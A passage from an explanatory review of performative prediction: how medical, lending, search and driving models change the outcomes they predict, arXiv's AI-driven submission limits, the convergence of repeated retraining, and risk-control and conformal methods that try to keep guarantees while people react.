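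A good model can also look worse because people act on its predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have a heart attack without treatment, and doesn't flag another 100, 20 of whom would. Its AUC is 0.62. Doctors then treat the flagged patients and halve their heart attacks. Both groups now have 20 heart attacks, so the AUC drops to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Someone who judged the model only by its AUC would want to switch it off, even though it helped prevent 20 heart attacks.

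Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful models kept or improved their AUC even with ordinary treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. In the paper's setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed any outcomes. Either doctors are treating the same patients as before, or the change in treatment made no difference. Forecasts that stay perfectly calibrated after deployment are therefore a bad sign for a hospital that wants the model to improve treatment.

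None of this measures real doctors. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) gets somewhat closer because it uses real health records, but it still assumes how doctors react. It takes a published model and its records, then simulates extra treatment for patients whom the model flagged and who had gone untreated. The measured AUC fell as the simulated doctors acted more often and as the treatment worked better, although the model itself was as good as before.

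In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) suggest recording how often staff follow the model, which is a fairly easy way to help interpret a fall in its accuracy. If accuracy falls when staff nearly always follow the model, the treatment may be working, but a fall when they rarely follow it needs another explanation.

### When doctors ignore the score

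Trials suggest that doctors may react much less than the simulations assume. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (2026) tested a score that estimates a patient's risk of losing a transplanted kidney within 360 days. The score had an excellent AUC of 0.923 among the 76 patients, but the trial found no benefit from showing it to doctors. In a survey afterwards, one doctor reported using the score all the time, and the others reported using it 0% to 30% of the time.

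Seventy-six patients are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and low use may not be the only reason for the result. But the case shows another limit of accuracy monitoring. With so little reaction to the score, the AUC was probably a fair measure of how well it predicts, but it did not show that the score was hardly helping patients.

*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) describes a pilot of a model that predicts death after surgery, in which staff also seldom complied or intervened. One difficulty was that doctors often have no clear action to take when a model predicts that a patient may die. This may explain much of the contrast with web search. A searcher can follow a ranking with one click, while a doctor needs time, a reason to trust the score, and a treatment that might work. An accurate model can therefore provoke much less reaction than a mediocre search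 ranking.

### arXiv limits submissions

The free online archive arXiv has already changed its rules because of AI. Scientists post papers there, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check submissions. AI tools have made papers much quicker to write. In September 2024, arXiv received 20,569 submissions. Two years later, it received 40,363 in a month, and those papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

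arXiv tightened its rules three times in about a year. In autumn 2025 it began to require outside peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science, a step that it might extend to other fields, according to The Decoder. In May 2026 it announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain references invented by AI. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the bans but doubted that arXiv could police them at scale. Then, on 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the limit on arXiv's behalf and called it a "stopgap" while the archive improved its moderation.

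Submissions to arXiv rose despite the limit, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One reason may be that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors. The day after the announcement, the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get round the limit by having different co-authors submit. That would be a reaction to arXiv's own reaction, but there is no published count of how often this happens. The limit also doesn't restrict people who submit only one or two papers a month, however many of them there are.

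One record month is not enough to tell whether the limit failed. October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose only 1%, from about 1,345 to 1,360. Over the previous two years they had grown by nearly 3% a month on average. The limit may have slowed the growth, or growth may usually be slow in October, and there is no arXiv without a limit to compare with.

The cause of the earlier growth is uncertain too. Boboris writes that AI tools are helping to drive it, but there may be other causes, and arXiv was already growing before these tools existed. September submissions doubled in the eight years from 2016 to 2024, then nearly doubled again in the next two. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, points out that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years. Some of that increase must come from more people doing research on AI, whether or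 not they use it to write.

Ordinary accuracy monitoring would not have revealed the problem, because a developer who tests a writing tool looks at one document at a time. Every document could pass while their combined number overwhelms the moderators. As Avasthi notes, rejected papers count towards a submitter's limit of two, so authors have a reason to hold back their weakest work. If they do, the average AI-assisted paper on arXiv will improve, which could make the tools look better even if they haven't changed.

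### Separating reaction from outside change

Suppose that a hospital installs a model and its complication rate falls from 10% to 8%. The staff might credit the model. But if the rate fell from 10% to 7% over the same period in similar hospitals without the model, the model probably did harm. The calculation is

change with the system = reaction + outside change,

change without the system = outside change.

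The reaction is the first line minus the second, which here is an increase of one percentage point. With only the first line, nobody can separate the reaction from the rest.

Hospital software is a real example of this difficulty. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled independent studies of prediction tools from Epic, a US maker of electronic health records. For a tool that identifies patients near the end of life, the average AUC was 0.76, against 0.89 in Epic's own figures. For one that predicts missed appointments, it was 0.61 against 0.77. Staff reactions to the predictions could explain part of this gap. If receptionists phone everyone the missed-appointment tool flags, and those patients then turn up, the tool will look less accurate than it is. But the hospitals in the studies may also have had different patients,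 or Epic's figures may have been too favourable from the start. A comparison with similar clinics where the tool ran but staff couldn't see its output would help show how much of the gap comes from staff reactions.

Researchers can sometimes find a comparison group without creating one. When Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, which the launch presumably did not affect. Agarwal and Sen find this approach compelling but note that any other event affecting English readers at the same time would distort the result. Their own study avoids that problem by using random assignment.

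For medical models, van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both favour cluster-randomised trials, which randomly select the doctors, wards or hospitals that get the model. Assigning whole groups helps because a doctor who has learned from the model on one patient may treat the next differently even without it. These trials are expensive and can take several years. Balcarcel et al. acknowledge that by the end, the patients and the standard treatments may have changed so much that the model needs testing again.

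Deliberate evasion is harder still to isolate. If scammers discover a wording that gets past a new filter, they can send it to everyone, including people in the control group. The comparison then misses part of the reaction because both groups have experienced it. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with five developers of AI safety tests, discusses how fixed tests for hate speech go out of date as its wording, targets and meanings change. Some of that change is ordinary slang and some may come from people dodging moderation, but the age of a test does not show how much comes from each. The interviewees who worked in industry relied on user logs, feedback and deliberate attempts to break their systems instead of published tests. Logs record what users do after a launch, but they mix reactions to the system with changes that have other causes.

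Even where a randomised experiment is possible, a bigger intervention affects its participants more. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues made only small rearrangements, partly because users notice when search results get worse. An experiment on Bing, part of the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service, ended after one week for that reason. The changes in the Mendler-Dünner study were mild enough that early testers gave no sign of noticing them, so the 19-point drop is a lower bound on how far a search engine could steer its users.

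## Does retraining on new data restore safety?

Retraining can make a model accurate again after people have reacted to it, as long as the reaction is weak enough, but an accurate model can still be unsafe. A model can become accurate by predicting harm that it helps to cause, and more retraining will then leave the model unchanged.

### How repeated retraining works

Retraining is a loop in which the developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits a new model to that data, and repeats with the new model.

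Suppose a lender's model predicts how many of every 100 borrowers will default. As in the earlier lending examples, higher predictions lead to higher interest rates and so to more defaults. If the model predicts θ defaults, the actual number is on average

10 + εθ.

Ten borrowers would default even if the model predicted no defaults, and each default it predicts adds ε more. Each retraining sets the new prediction to the average number of defaults the lender has just observed.

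Suppose ε = 0.5 and the model first predicts 0 defaults. Ten borrowers default, so the lender retrains the model to predict 10. Interest rates go up, and 15 borrowers default. The next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, approaching 20. Retraining would not change a prediction of 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

The model's error halves every round, from 10 to 5 to 2.5, while the number of defaults keeps rising. In the end the model is right on average, and twice as many people default as before. If the lender had guaranteed no more than 15 defaults, the third model would break the guarantee, even though it is more accurate than the first two.

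With ε = 1.2, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and 99.3. The seventh retraining would give a prediction of 129 defaults among 100 borrowers, so the formula must stop holding before then, but by that point nearly everyone has defaulted.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under a condition on the sensitivity ε and two properties of the loss. The loss is γ-strongly convex if, plotted against the model's parameters, it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ. It then has a single lowest point with no flat stretch around it. The loss is β-smooth if its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.

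Now take two models whose parameters differ by a distance *d*. The data they induce differ by at most ε*d*, by the definition of sensitivity. The two properties of the loss ensure that the best fits to those two sets of data differ by at most β/γ times as much. One round of retraining therefore turns a difference of *d* into a difference of at most

ε(β/γ)*d*.

If ε < γ/β, the factor in front of *d* is below 1, so each round brings the models closer together, and they converge on a single stable point wherever they started. The lender's loss is squared error, for which γ = β, so the threshold is 1. With ε = 0.5, the distance from the stable point halves each round, as in the example.

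If any one of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example for each. In one, the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, and retraining moves the model back and forth forever between the two ends of its range, even if the world reacts only weakly to it.

Failing the condition does not always lead to trouble, though. The same researchers simulated a credit-scoring system with records of 18,357 people, who could alter three of their ten features to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed when it was large. Only one of the settings, ε = 0.01, met the theorem's condition, so the condition was stricter than this problem needed. (The records were real, but the researchers chose how people reacted.)

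Meeting the condition doesn't limit the harm either. If ε is 0.9 in the lender's example, retraining still converges, but the stable point is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, where every borrower defaults and the model correctly predicts it.

### When the reaction is too strong

Developers can make retraining converge even under a strong reaction by adding a penalty for large predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a model of the same form as the lender's. With a penalty of strength δ, each round replaces θ with

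(10 + εθ)/(1 + δ).

With ε = 1.2 and δ = 1, the predictions approach 12.5 instead of growing without bound. At that point, 25 borrowers default, so the prediction is half the true figure, and retraining will never correct it.

Whether this matters depends on how the predictions are used. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video, and the penalty shrinks all the predictions in the same proportion. The platform can still rank its videos by quality because the order doesn't change. But a lender that took 12.5 literally would set aside only half the money it needed.

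The penalty also lowers the harm in the lender's case, because lower predictions lead to lower interest rates. But if hospital staff take precautions when a model predicts danger, shrinking the predictions would lead to fewer precautions and more harm.

Hardt also shows how to measure the reaction from two rounds of retraining. In the lender's first example, the prediction rose by 5, from 10 to 15, and then by 2.5. The second rise divided by the first is ε, here 0.5. In the second example, the rises were 12 and 14.4, so ε was 1.2. A lender could therefore detect a runaway reaction when the prediction reached 36, before it reached 99.

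This works only if nothing else changes in the meantime. Suppose a recession raises the baseline from 10 defaults to 12 just before the last of those retrainings. With a true ε of 0.5, the predictions are 10, 15 and 19.5, and the ratio is 0.9. The lender would estimate the reaction at nearly twice its true strength.

Another remedy is to keep the data from earlier deployments. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on a combination of old and new data converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the newest data alone. A simple calculation shows where this helps. Suppose raising the prediction by one unit lowers the outcome by 1.2 units, as when drivers avoid a road that an app predicts will be busy. Retraining on the newest data alone then overshoots by more each round, but averaging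 the last two rounds of data makes the swings die out. If raising the prediction by one unit instead raises the outcome by 1.2 units, as with the lender, the error still grows under the same averaging, only more slowly.

### Stable points and performative optima

The developer may want the performative optimum rather than a stable point. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A stable point can have a higher loss, because a different model might do better on the data that its deployment would produce.

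The lender's example shows the difference if we score the model on each borrower separately, with 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Its average squared error is then

(predicted rate − actual rate)² + actual rate × (1 − actual rate).

A lender's total prediction error has two parts. The first is the model's error about the average default rate, which is zero at a stable point. The second is the unpredictability of individual borrowers, which is greatest when half of them default. A lender can sometimes reduce the total by predicting the wrong average, if that prediction pushes the actual rate towards 0% or 100% and so makes borrowers easier to predict.

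The table gives results for ε = 0.5 and two baselines. A baseline is the share of borrowers who default when the model predicts that none will.

| Baseline | Model | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stable point | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 10% | Performative optimum | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 30% | Stable point | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 30% | Performative optimum | 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

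With the lower baseline, the optimum has half as many defaults as the stable point. With the higher one, it raises defaults from 60% to 80%, because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone defaults. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, derive the general formula behind these figures and find that minimising the performative risk can push outcomes towards extremes when outcomes move in the same direction as predictions.

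So the optimum is best only by the measure the developer chose. If the loss counted defaults instead of prediction errors, the best model would predict no defaults in either case, and the default rate would stay at 10% or 30%.

In some problems the stable point is also the optimum. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, give the example of an app that predicts journey times. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in the sun and 42 in the rain, and that each minute predicted above 30 deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by half a minute. If the app predicts 38 minutes on a rainy day, the trip takes exactly 38 minutes. The forecast has zero error, so the model is both stable and optimal, and the drivers' reaction has made the trip faster.

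Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the two kinds of model are close when the reaction is weak. The distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. For the lender with ε = 0.5, this bound allows the two predictions to differ by up to 50 percentage points, which is little help. With ε = 0.01, it allows a difference of at most one percentage point.

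An optimal model is also harder to recognise than a stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it induces and getting the same model back. To confirm that it is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would induce.

### Slow reactions and memory

The examples so far assume that people react fully before the next retraining. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) give conditions under which retraining still converges in a version of the theory with memory, where some groups can learn about a new model sooner than others or have more resources for responding to it.

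Suppose the borrowers' default rate moves only halfway each month toward the rate that the new model would eventually cause. The lender starts with 10 defaults and a model that predicts 10. A full reaction would bring 15 defaults in the first month, but the slow one brings 12.5. With monthly retraining, the next figures are about 14.4 and 15.8, and they still approach 20. A one-month trial would record only a quarter of the eventual increase, and the model's error would be half as large as with a full reaction.

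Memory also makes the damage slower to undo. If the lender withdraws the model once defaults reach 20, they fall to 15 the next month and 12.5 the month after.

How often the developer releases an updated model also matters. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues compared updating a model after every new case with collecting many cases before each release. Both methods converge under the same condition, ε < γ/β. In their simulations, updating after every case generally worked better when the world reacted weakly to the model, and releasing less often worked better when it reacted strongly.

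Fast updating can also hide people's reaction from the developer. If a new model comes out before people have adapted to it, its first results measure how well it fits a world that is still responding to the old one. Tsoy and colleagues find that a provider who looks only at these immediate results does best with an unbiased prediction, but one who also counts later results can gain by deliberately making a biased prediction now, because this shifts future outcomes toward ones that are easier to predict.

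### Systems that act

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory of retraining to systems that take a series of actions. A policy is stable if it earns the most reward in the environment it produces, and optimal if it earns the most reward when every policy is evaluated in the environment that policy would produce.

They assume that a small change in how the system behaves causes only a small change in the rewards and in the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Two sensitivities, ε_r for rewards and ε_p for these transition probabilities, set the limits. At each retraining the developer finds the best policy for the latest environment, with a penalty of strength λ that favours spreading activity evenly across states and actions. This process converges to a stable point of the penalised problem if

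λ > 12*S*^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5*S*ε_p) / (1 − *g*)⁴,

where *S* is the number of states and *g* is the discount factor, by which each later reward counts for less than the one before.

The required penalty can be very large. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to be nearly 2 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the system can earn at most 10 in total. With two actions per state, the penalty would run into millions whatever the system did, so it would learn mainly to spread its activity evenly and would hardly pursue the reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller penalty may work in practice, though the theorem does not guarantee it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank et al., 2024) proves convergence under a comparable condition when the environment adjusts gradually.

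Mandal and colleagues also show that a stable policy can be worse than the optimum even with one state and two actions. In their example, using action *a* more often lowers the reward for *a* and raises the reward for *b*. The reward for *b* is higher whenever the system uses *a* at all, so retraining moves the system towards always using *b*, which gives a reward of 0.5 per step. If the effect on rewards has a strength of 0.2, using *a* in a quarter of steps would give an average of 0.525, because it raises the reward for *b* in the other steps. Retraining doesn't lead to this better policy because it treats the current rewards as fixed.

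Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first method that provably gets as close as desired to the optimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the precision. The method tries pairs of policies that differ slightly from the current one in opposite directions. It measures the reward each policy earns in the environment that policy produces, rather than treating the latest environment as fixed. From many such pairs, it estimates which direction raises the reward, then moves the policy slightly that way. In a small simulation, it earned more reward than repeated retraining.

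The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly, without jumps or kinks, and the system to visit every state often enough. It also requires a bonus for random behaviour that is large compared with the environment's reaction. The optimum is therefore the best policy for the reward plus this bonus, not for the reward alone.

Both the method and its result raise safety problems. Halving the acceptable error takes roughly sixteen times as many trials, and without a reliable simulator every trial is a deployment in the real world. Because of the bonus for randomness, the final policy gives every available action some minimum probability in every state. If one of those actions is dangerous, the system will sometimes take it unless the designers removed it beforehand.

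### When small changes cause abrupt reactions

All these results assume that similar models provoke similar reactions, but people often react only when a prediction crosses a threshold. A traffic forecast can illustrate an example from Perdomo and colleagues. If an app predicts at least a 50% chance of a jam, every driver avoids the road and it stays clear. If it predicts less than 50%, they all take the road and it jams. No stable point exists, so retraining never settles. An app retrained daily on the previous day's traffic alternates between predicting a certain jam and predicting a clear road, and it is completely wrong every day.

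The developer can avoid this problem by choosing at random between models. Suppose the app predicts 50% on half of the days and 49.9% on the others. The road then jams on half of the days, and no single forecast would have fitted those days noticeably better. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that standard learning algorithms can find such mixtures however abruptly people react. The results also hold when the data depend on all the models deployed so far. But the test of stability compares models only on the days that actually occurred, so a mixture can pass it even though the road still jams on half of the days.

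For systems that act, mixing is less effective. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is locally stable if, to a first approximation, the system would gain nothing by acting differently in the states it already visits. It is globally stable if no single alternative policy would have achieved a higher average reward in the environments that the mixture produced. Global stability is sometimes impossible, but Mandal proves that a learning algorithm can always reach local stability, however abrupt the reactions. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the guaranteed upper limit on the distance from local stability.

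The proof uses a chain of steps that the system must survive. At each step, one of two actions is safe and the other fails with a fixed probability. The environment has two forms, which differ in which action is safe, and it always takes the form that is worse for the deployed policy. Suppose there are ten steps and the risky action fails 20% of the time. A developer alternates at random between two policies that choose almost evenly between the actions, each leaning slightly towards a different one, and the system survives about 35% of the time. The first action was safe in half of the recorded runs, so a policy that always chose it would have survived 55% of them, which looks like a large improvement. But when the developer deploys this policy, the environment makes the first action the risky one, and the system survives only 11% of the time.

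Mandal proves that no mixture avoids this problem in such a chain. Some alternative always looks better in the records by at least a fixed margin, so a developer who retrains on past data will always find an apparent reason to switch.

The result improves if the environment can change only within a limited range, even if it changes abruptly. Let ε_P be the furthest that the transition probabilities can move from a reference point. Mandal's algorithm then approaches global stability to within about *g*ε_P/(1 − *g*)³, which is 900 times ε_P when the discount factor *g* is 0.9. Since the total reward is then at most 10, the guarantee means little unless ε_P is around 0.001 or less. Mandal also proves that with a limited number of trial runs, no method can guarantee a gap below *g*ε_P/(8(1 − *g*)), which is about 1.1 times ε_P. The smallest gap that can be guaranteed could lie anywhere between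 these two bounds.

### Outside change and reaction together

In the mixture of outside change and reaction that Lee and Zrnic study, retraining works if

ε < γ / ((1 − α)β),

where α is the smallest share of the data that comes from outside in any round. This condition is easier to meet than the original one, because the model affects only part of the data. Suppose half of the lender's borrowers have fixed interest rates and always default at a rate of 10 in 100, while the other half react with ε = 1.2. Total defaults are then 10 + 0.6θ. Retraining, which used to diverge, now converges to 25.

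If the outside part moves, the stable point moves too, and retraining has to keep following it. Suppose ε is 0.5 and a worsening economy adds one default to the baseline every round. Defaults eventually rise by two per round, because the reaction doubles the outside trend, and each prediction is then two too low. Lee and Zrnic measure this lag by regret, the total extra loss over time compared with using each round's stable point. They prove that regret is at most a constant times the model's initial distance from the stable point plus the total distance the stable point moves. Retraining therefore works well under slow drift and badly under rapid, unpredictable change.

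A simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people varied the share of the data that came from outside the model's influence. A larger share increased the regret when the outside data jumped at random each round, but reduced it when the outside data stayed fixed, because more of the data then stayed the same whatever the model did. A developer who knows only that half of a shift came from outside therefore can't tell whether that makes retraining more or less reliable. The researchers chose the form of people's reactions, and the theory requires a strongly convex loss and a reaction without jumps.

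Regret here is measured against a stable point, so a method with low regret can still cause a lot of harm. The lender whose model has settled at 25 defaults has no further regret. Lee and Zrnic also analyse methods that aim for the performative optimum. One of them deploys two slightly different models in each round, for instance one to each half of the population, and uses the difference in their losses to choose the next step. The developer learns how people react, but half of the population gets the worse model each time.

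## Which methods keep a guarantee valid while the world responds?

Several recent methods try to keep harm within a limit while people or machines adapt to a system. One loosens a cautious system in small steps, another recalculates a robot's safety margin after others have responded to the previous margin, and a third makes a system more cautious when the predicted change is too fast for it to keep up with. These methods go further than retraining because they target harm directly rather than accuracy. But each works only if the developer knows something about the change in advance, such as how strong the reaction can get, and the evidence for them comes from simulations.

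### Loosening a threshold in small steps

*Performative Risk Control* applies to systems that have a setting cautious enough to cause no harm. Its main example is a lender that approves some loans automatically. A model predicts each applicant's chance of a serious default, and the software approves everyone below a cut-off and sends the rest to human staff. The harm is the share of all applicants who default after the software approves them. With a cut-off of zero, staff review every application, so this harm is zero.

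The lender starts there and raises the cut-off in rounds. In each round it collects a sample of cases under the current cut-off, then looks for the highest new cut-off at which

observed harm + sampling margin + τ × (new cut-off − current cut-off) ≤ limit.

The observed harm is the share of the current sample that the new cut-off would wrongly approve. The sampling margin allows for chance error in the sample. The last term allows for applicants' reaction to the change. The lender chooses τ.

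Suppose the limit is 5% and the current cut-off is 0.10. A cut-off of 0.12 would wrongly approve 3% of the current sample, the sampling margin is one percentage point, and τ is 0.5. The last term is 0.5 × 0.02, or one percentage point, so the total is exactly 5% and the lender can move to 0.12 but no further. If τ were 2, the last term would be four points, and the lender would have to take a smaller step. Once applicants have responded to the new cut-off, the lender collects a fresh sample. That sample already reflects their response, so the last term restarts from zero.

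Raising the cut-off changes both which applicants the software approves and how applicants present themselves. The existing sample shows the first effect. The second is limited by the sensitivity, which is the most that the distribution of losses can move per unit of change in the cut-off. If τ is at least that large, the allowance is big enough. By the theorem, harm then stays within the limit at every cut-off along the way, with a probability the lender chooses. The final cut-off is also not much stricter than necessary. If the sample is too small or τ is too large for any workable step size, the cut-off stays at zero, which is safe but leaves all the work to the staff.

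The experiment used records from a public credit-scoring competition, with simulated applicants who could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that would get them approved. It limited harm to 30%, used 2,000 cases per round and allowed a 10% chance of failure. The calculated sensitivity was at most 1.38. With τ at 1 or 2, harm almost always ended up between 21.8% and 30%, as intended. The failure rate exceeded the permitted 10% only when τ fell below a value somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, so the calculated sensitivity was several times larger than this simulation required.

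A 30% limit is lenient, however, because about 43% of these applicants defaulted, so approving everyone would have exceeded the limit by only 13 points. For a population with a 6.4% default rate, the researchers instead limited the average of the worst tenth of losses. This required 10,000 cases per round and a τ at least ten times the sensitivity.

The researchers could calculate the sensitivity because they had invented the applicants' reaction themselves. They multiplied the share of applicants who default, 0.432, by the greatest concentration of defaulters at any point on the score scale, 3.20. A real lender doesn't know how applicants will respond, so the researchers suggest estimating the sensitivity from knowledge of the field. By this formula, no value of τ is large enough if many future defaulters have exactly the same score, because a tiny rise in the cut-off can let them all through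 at once, as with the senders in the earlier example who edited their messages to get under a filter's threshold.

The method also requires data on which rejected applicants would have defaulted, which real lenders never get. It assumes that each sample contains applicants' full reaction to the current cut-off, so it will understate the harm if they react slowly. A recession between two rounds could also break the guarantee, because τ allows only for the reaction to the cut-off.

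### A safety margin that changes how others move

A self-driving vehicle has to predict where others will go and leave room for its mistakes. Conformal prediction, the method from which conformal risk control developed, is a standard way to decide how much room to leave. Engineers record how far off past predictions were, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and choose one near the large end. With 99 recorded errors and a target of 90%, they choose the 90th smallest, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that error is 1.2 metres, the next error will be at most 1.2 metres with a probability of at least 90%, as long as the next case is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

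Using the margin undermines that condition, because others respond to it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* therefore recalculates the margin in a loop. The vehicle first drives with no margin while the engineers record 250 encounters. Its planner looks one second ahead in ten equal steps, and the engineers calculate a separate margin for each step from the largest error in every encounter. The vehicle then drives with these margins while the engineers record another 250 encounters and recalculate. To avoid sudden jumps, they blend each new margin with the previous one, giving the new one a weight of 80% or 90%. They repeat this until the margins barely change.

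The goal is a margin that is still correct after everyone has responded to it, similar to a stable point in retraining. Updating the margin after each response provably converges to such a margin if the effect of the margin on others' movements, multiplied by the effect of those movements on the next margin, is below 1. The guarantee that prediction errors stay within the margin with the desired probability applies only after convergence.

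The researchers compared four approaches in simulation. In the two-vehicle tests, only one vehicle used a margin, and the margin could be wrong 15% of the time. In the three-vehicle tests, all three used margins, and the allowed error rate was 10%. In the table, "outside margin" is the share of predictions that were wrong by more than the margin, and "success" means the vehicle arrived within 30 seconds without any collisions.

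| Margin | Two vehicles: collisions | Outside margin | Success | Three vehicles: collisions | Outside margin | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | – | 57% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calculated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalculated in a loop | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Loop with retrained predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

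With two vehicles, the margin calculated once was much too wide, so the vehicle took long detours and sometimes neither vehicle would go first. With three vehicles, the same approach made the margins far too narrow, and predictions fell outside them four times as often as the target allowed. Even a designer who knew that others would react could not have known whether to widen or narrow the margin.

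Recalculating brought the errors close to the target in both settings, although 11.0% is slightly above a target of 10%. The gain was clearer in completed journeys than in collisions between two vehicles. The single calculation had no such collisions in 200 test runs and the loops had one and three, which is too few to tell the methods apart.

Most of the harm came before the margin stabilized. In the two-vehicle loop without retraining, the collision rate was 42.5% with no margin, then 0%, 6.5%, 2.5% and 0.5% in successive rounds. At the initial rate, the first 250 recorded encounters would include about 106 crashes, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. After the first margin prevented every collision in testing, the next recalculation narrowed it. Engineers could start with a wide margin instead, and the loop will reach the same stable margin if the convergence condition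 holds. But it could still narrow the margin too far before settling there.

The researchers assume the convergence condition holds, and justify this by supposing that behaviour changes smoothly with the margin. Drivers at a junction don't always behave like that, since a slightly larger gap can change who goes first. When they ran the three-vehicle loop, without retraining, past its stopping point, the margins began to swing again, so the loop had probably stopped near an unstable point. The simulated vehicles also all used the same kind of planner, so they were more alike than human drivers are.

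*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes another approach to agents whose actions affect the data they see. It reweights the existing calibration data to adjust for how the new policy was chosen using that data. In general, reweighting can correct for cases in the old data becoming more or less common, but not for a response that is missing from that data.

### How much data a stable guarantee needs

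A stable margin or prediction can be very hard to certify when the reaction is strong. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove how the amount of data needed depends on the sensitivity L, measured by total variation distance. For the lender in the retraining examples, L equals ε.

If L is below 1, conformal prediction can still give a useful guarantee at a stable point, but the number of cases it needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, it needs four times as many cases at L = 0.5 and 100 times as many at L = 0.9, because feedback magnifies small differences. Suppose that if the model predicted no defaults, 1 in 100 borrowers would default in one town and 2 in 100 in another. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the stable points are 10 and 20 defaults per 100 borrowers. To tell which one it is heading for, the lender has to detect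 the original gap of one default, which is a tenth of the final gap. That takes about 100 times as many cases as detecting the final gap would, because chance error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

In Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations, keeping the error rate within two percentage points of the target took about 200 cases when there was no reaction and about 1,300 at L = 0.7, according to a curve fitted to the results. In a separate test with credit records and simulated manipulation, ordinary conformal prediction calibrated on old data fell well below its target of 90%. A version that retrained the model repeatedly and then calibrated it on fresh data stayed close to 90%, but its prediction ranges were wider.

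If L is 1 or more, they prove that no method can promise both the desired accuracy and an informative answer in every environment with that sensitivity. For example, the default rate might always come out slightly above the prediction in one town and slightly below it in another. The two towns would look almost identical at any single deployment, but retraining would lead to nearly everyone defaulting in the first and nearly no one in the second, so a prediction that is right for one town would be wrong for the other. The lender could avoid errors by always answering "default or repayment", but that answer gives no information.

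This result concerns the worst case, so a developer who knows more about an environment than its sensitivity may still succeed. It is also consistent with *Performative Risk Control*, which worked with a sensitivity bound of 1.38. That bound measures the effect on losses rather than on the data as a whole, and the lender in that method can always send every application to staff.

### When change outpaces recovery

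All of these procedures need time to collect data after each change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, considers what a learner should do when the world changes faster than the learner can recover safe behaviour. The method responds to forecast change, whatever the cause, so it does not need to model how the world reacts to the learner.

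In the paper's driving example, the program summarizes recent traffic as a list of numbers, its "context", and forecasts the context ten updates ahead. The distance between the current and forecast contexts measures how much the program will need to adjust. Because the forecast always covers the same period, a larger distance also means faster change. The program compares this distance with its capacity, an estimate of the largest change it has recovered from before. It counts as having recovered if the rate of unsafe events stayed below a tolerated level over the next 1,000 steps.

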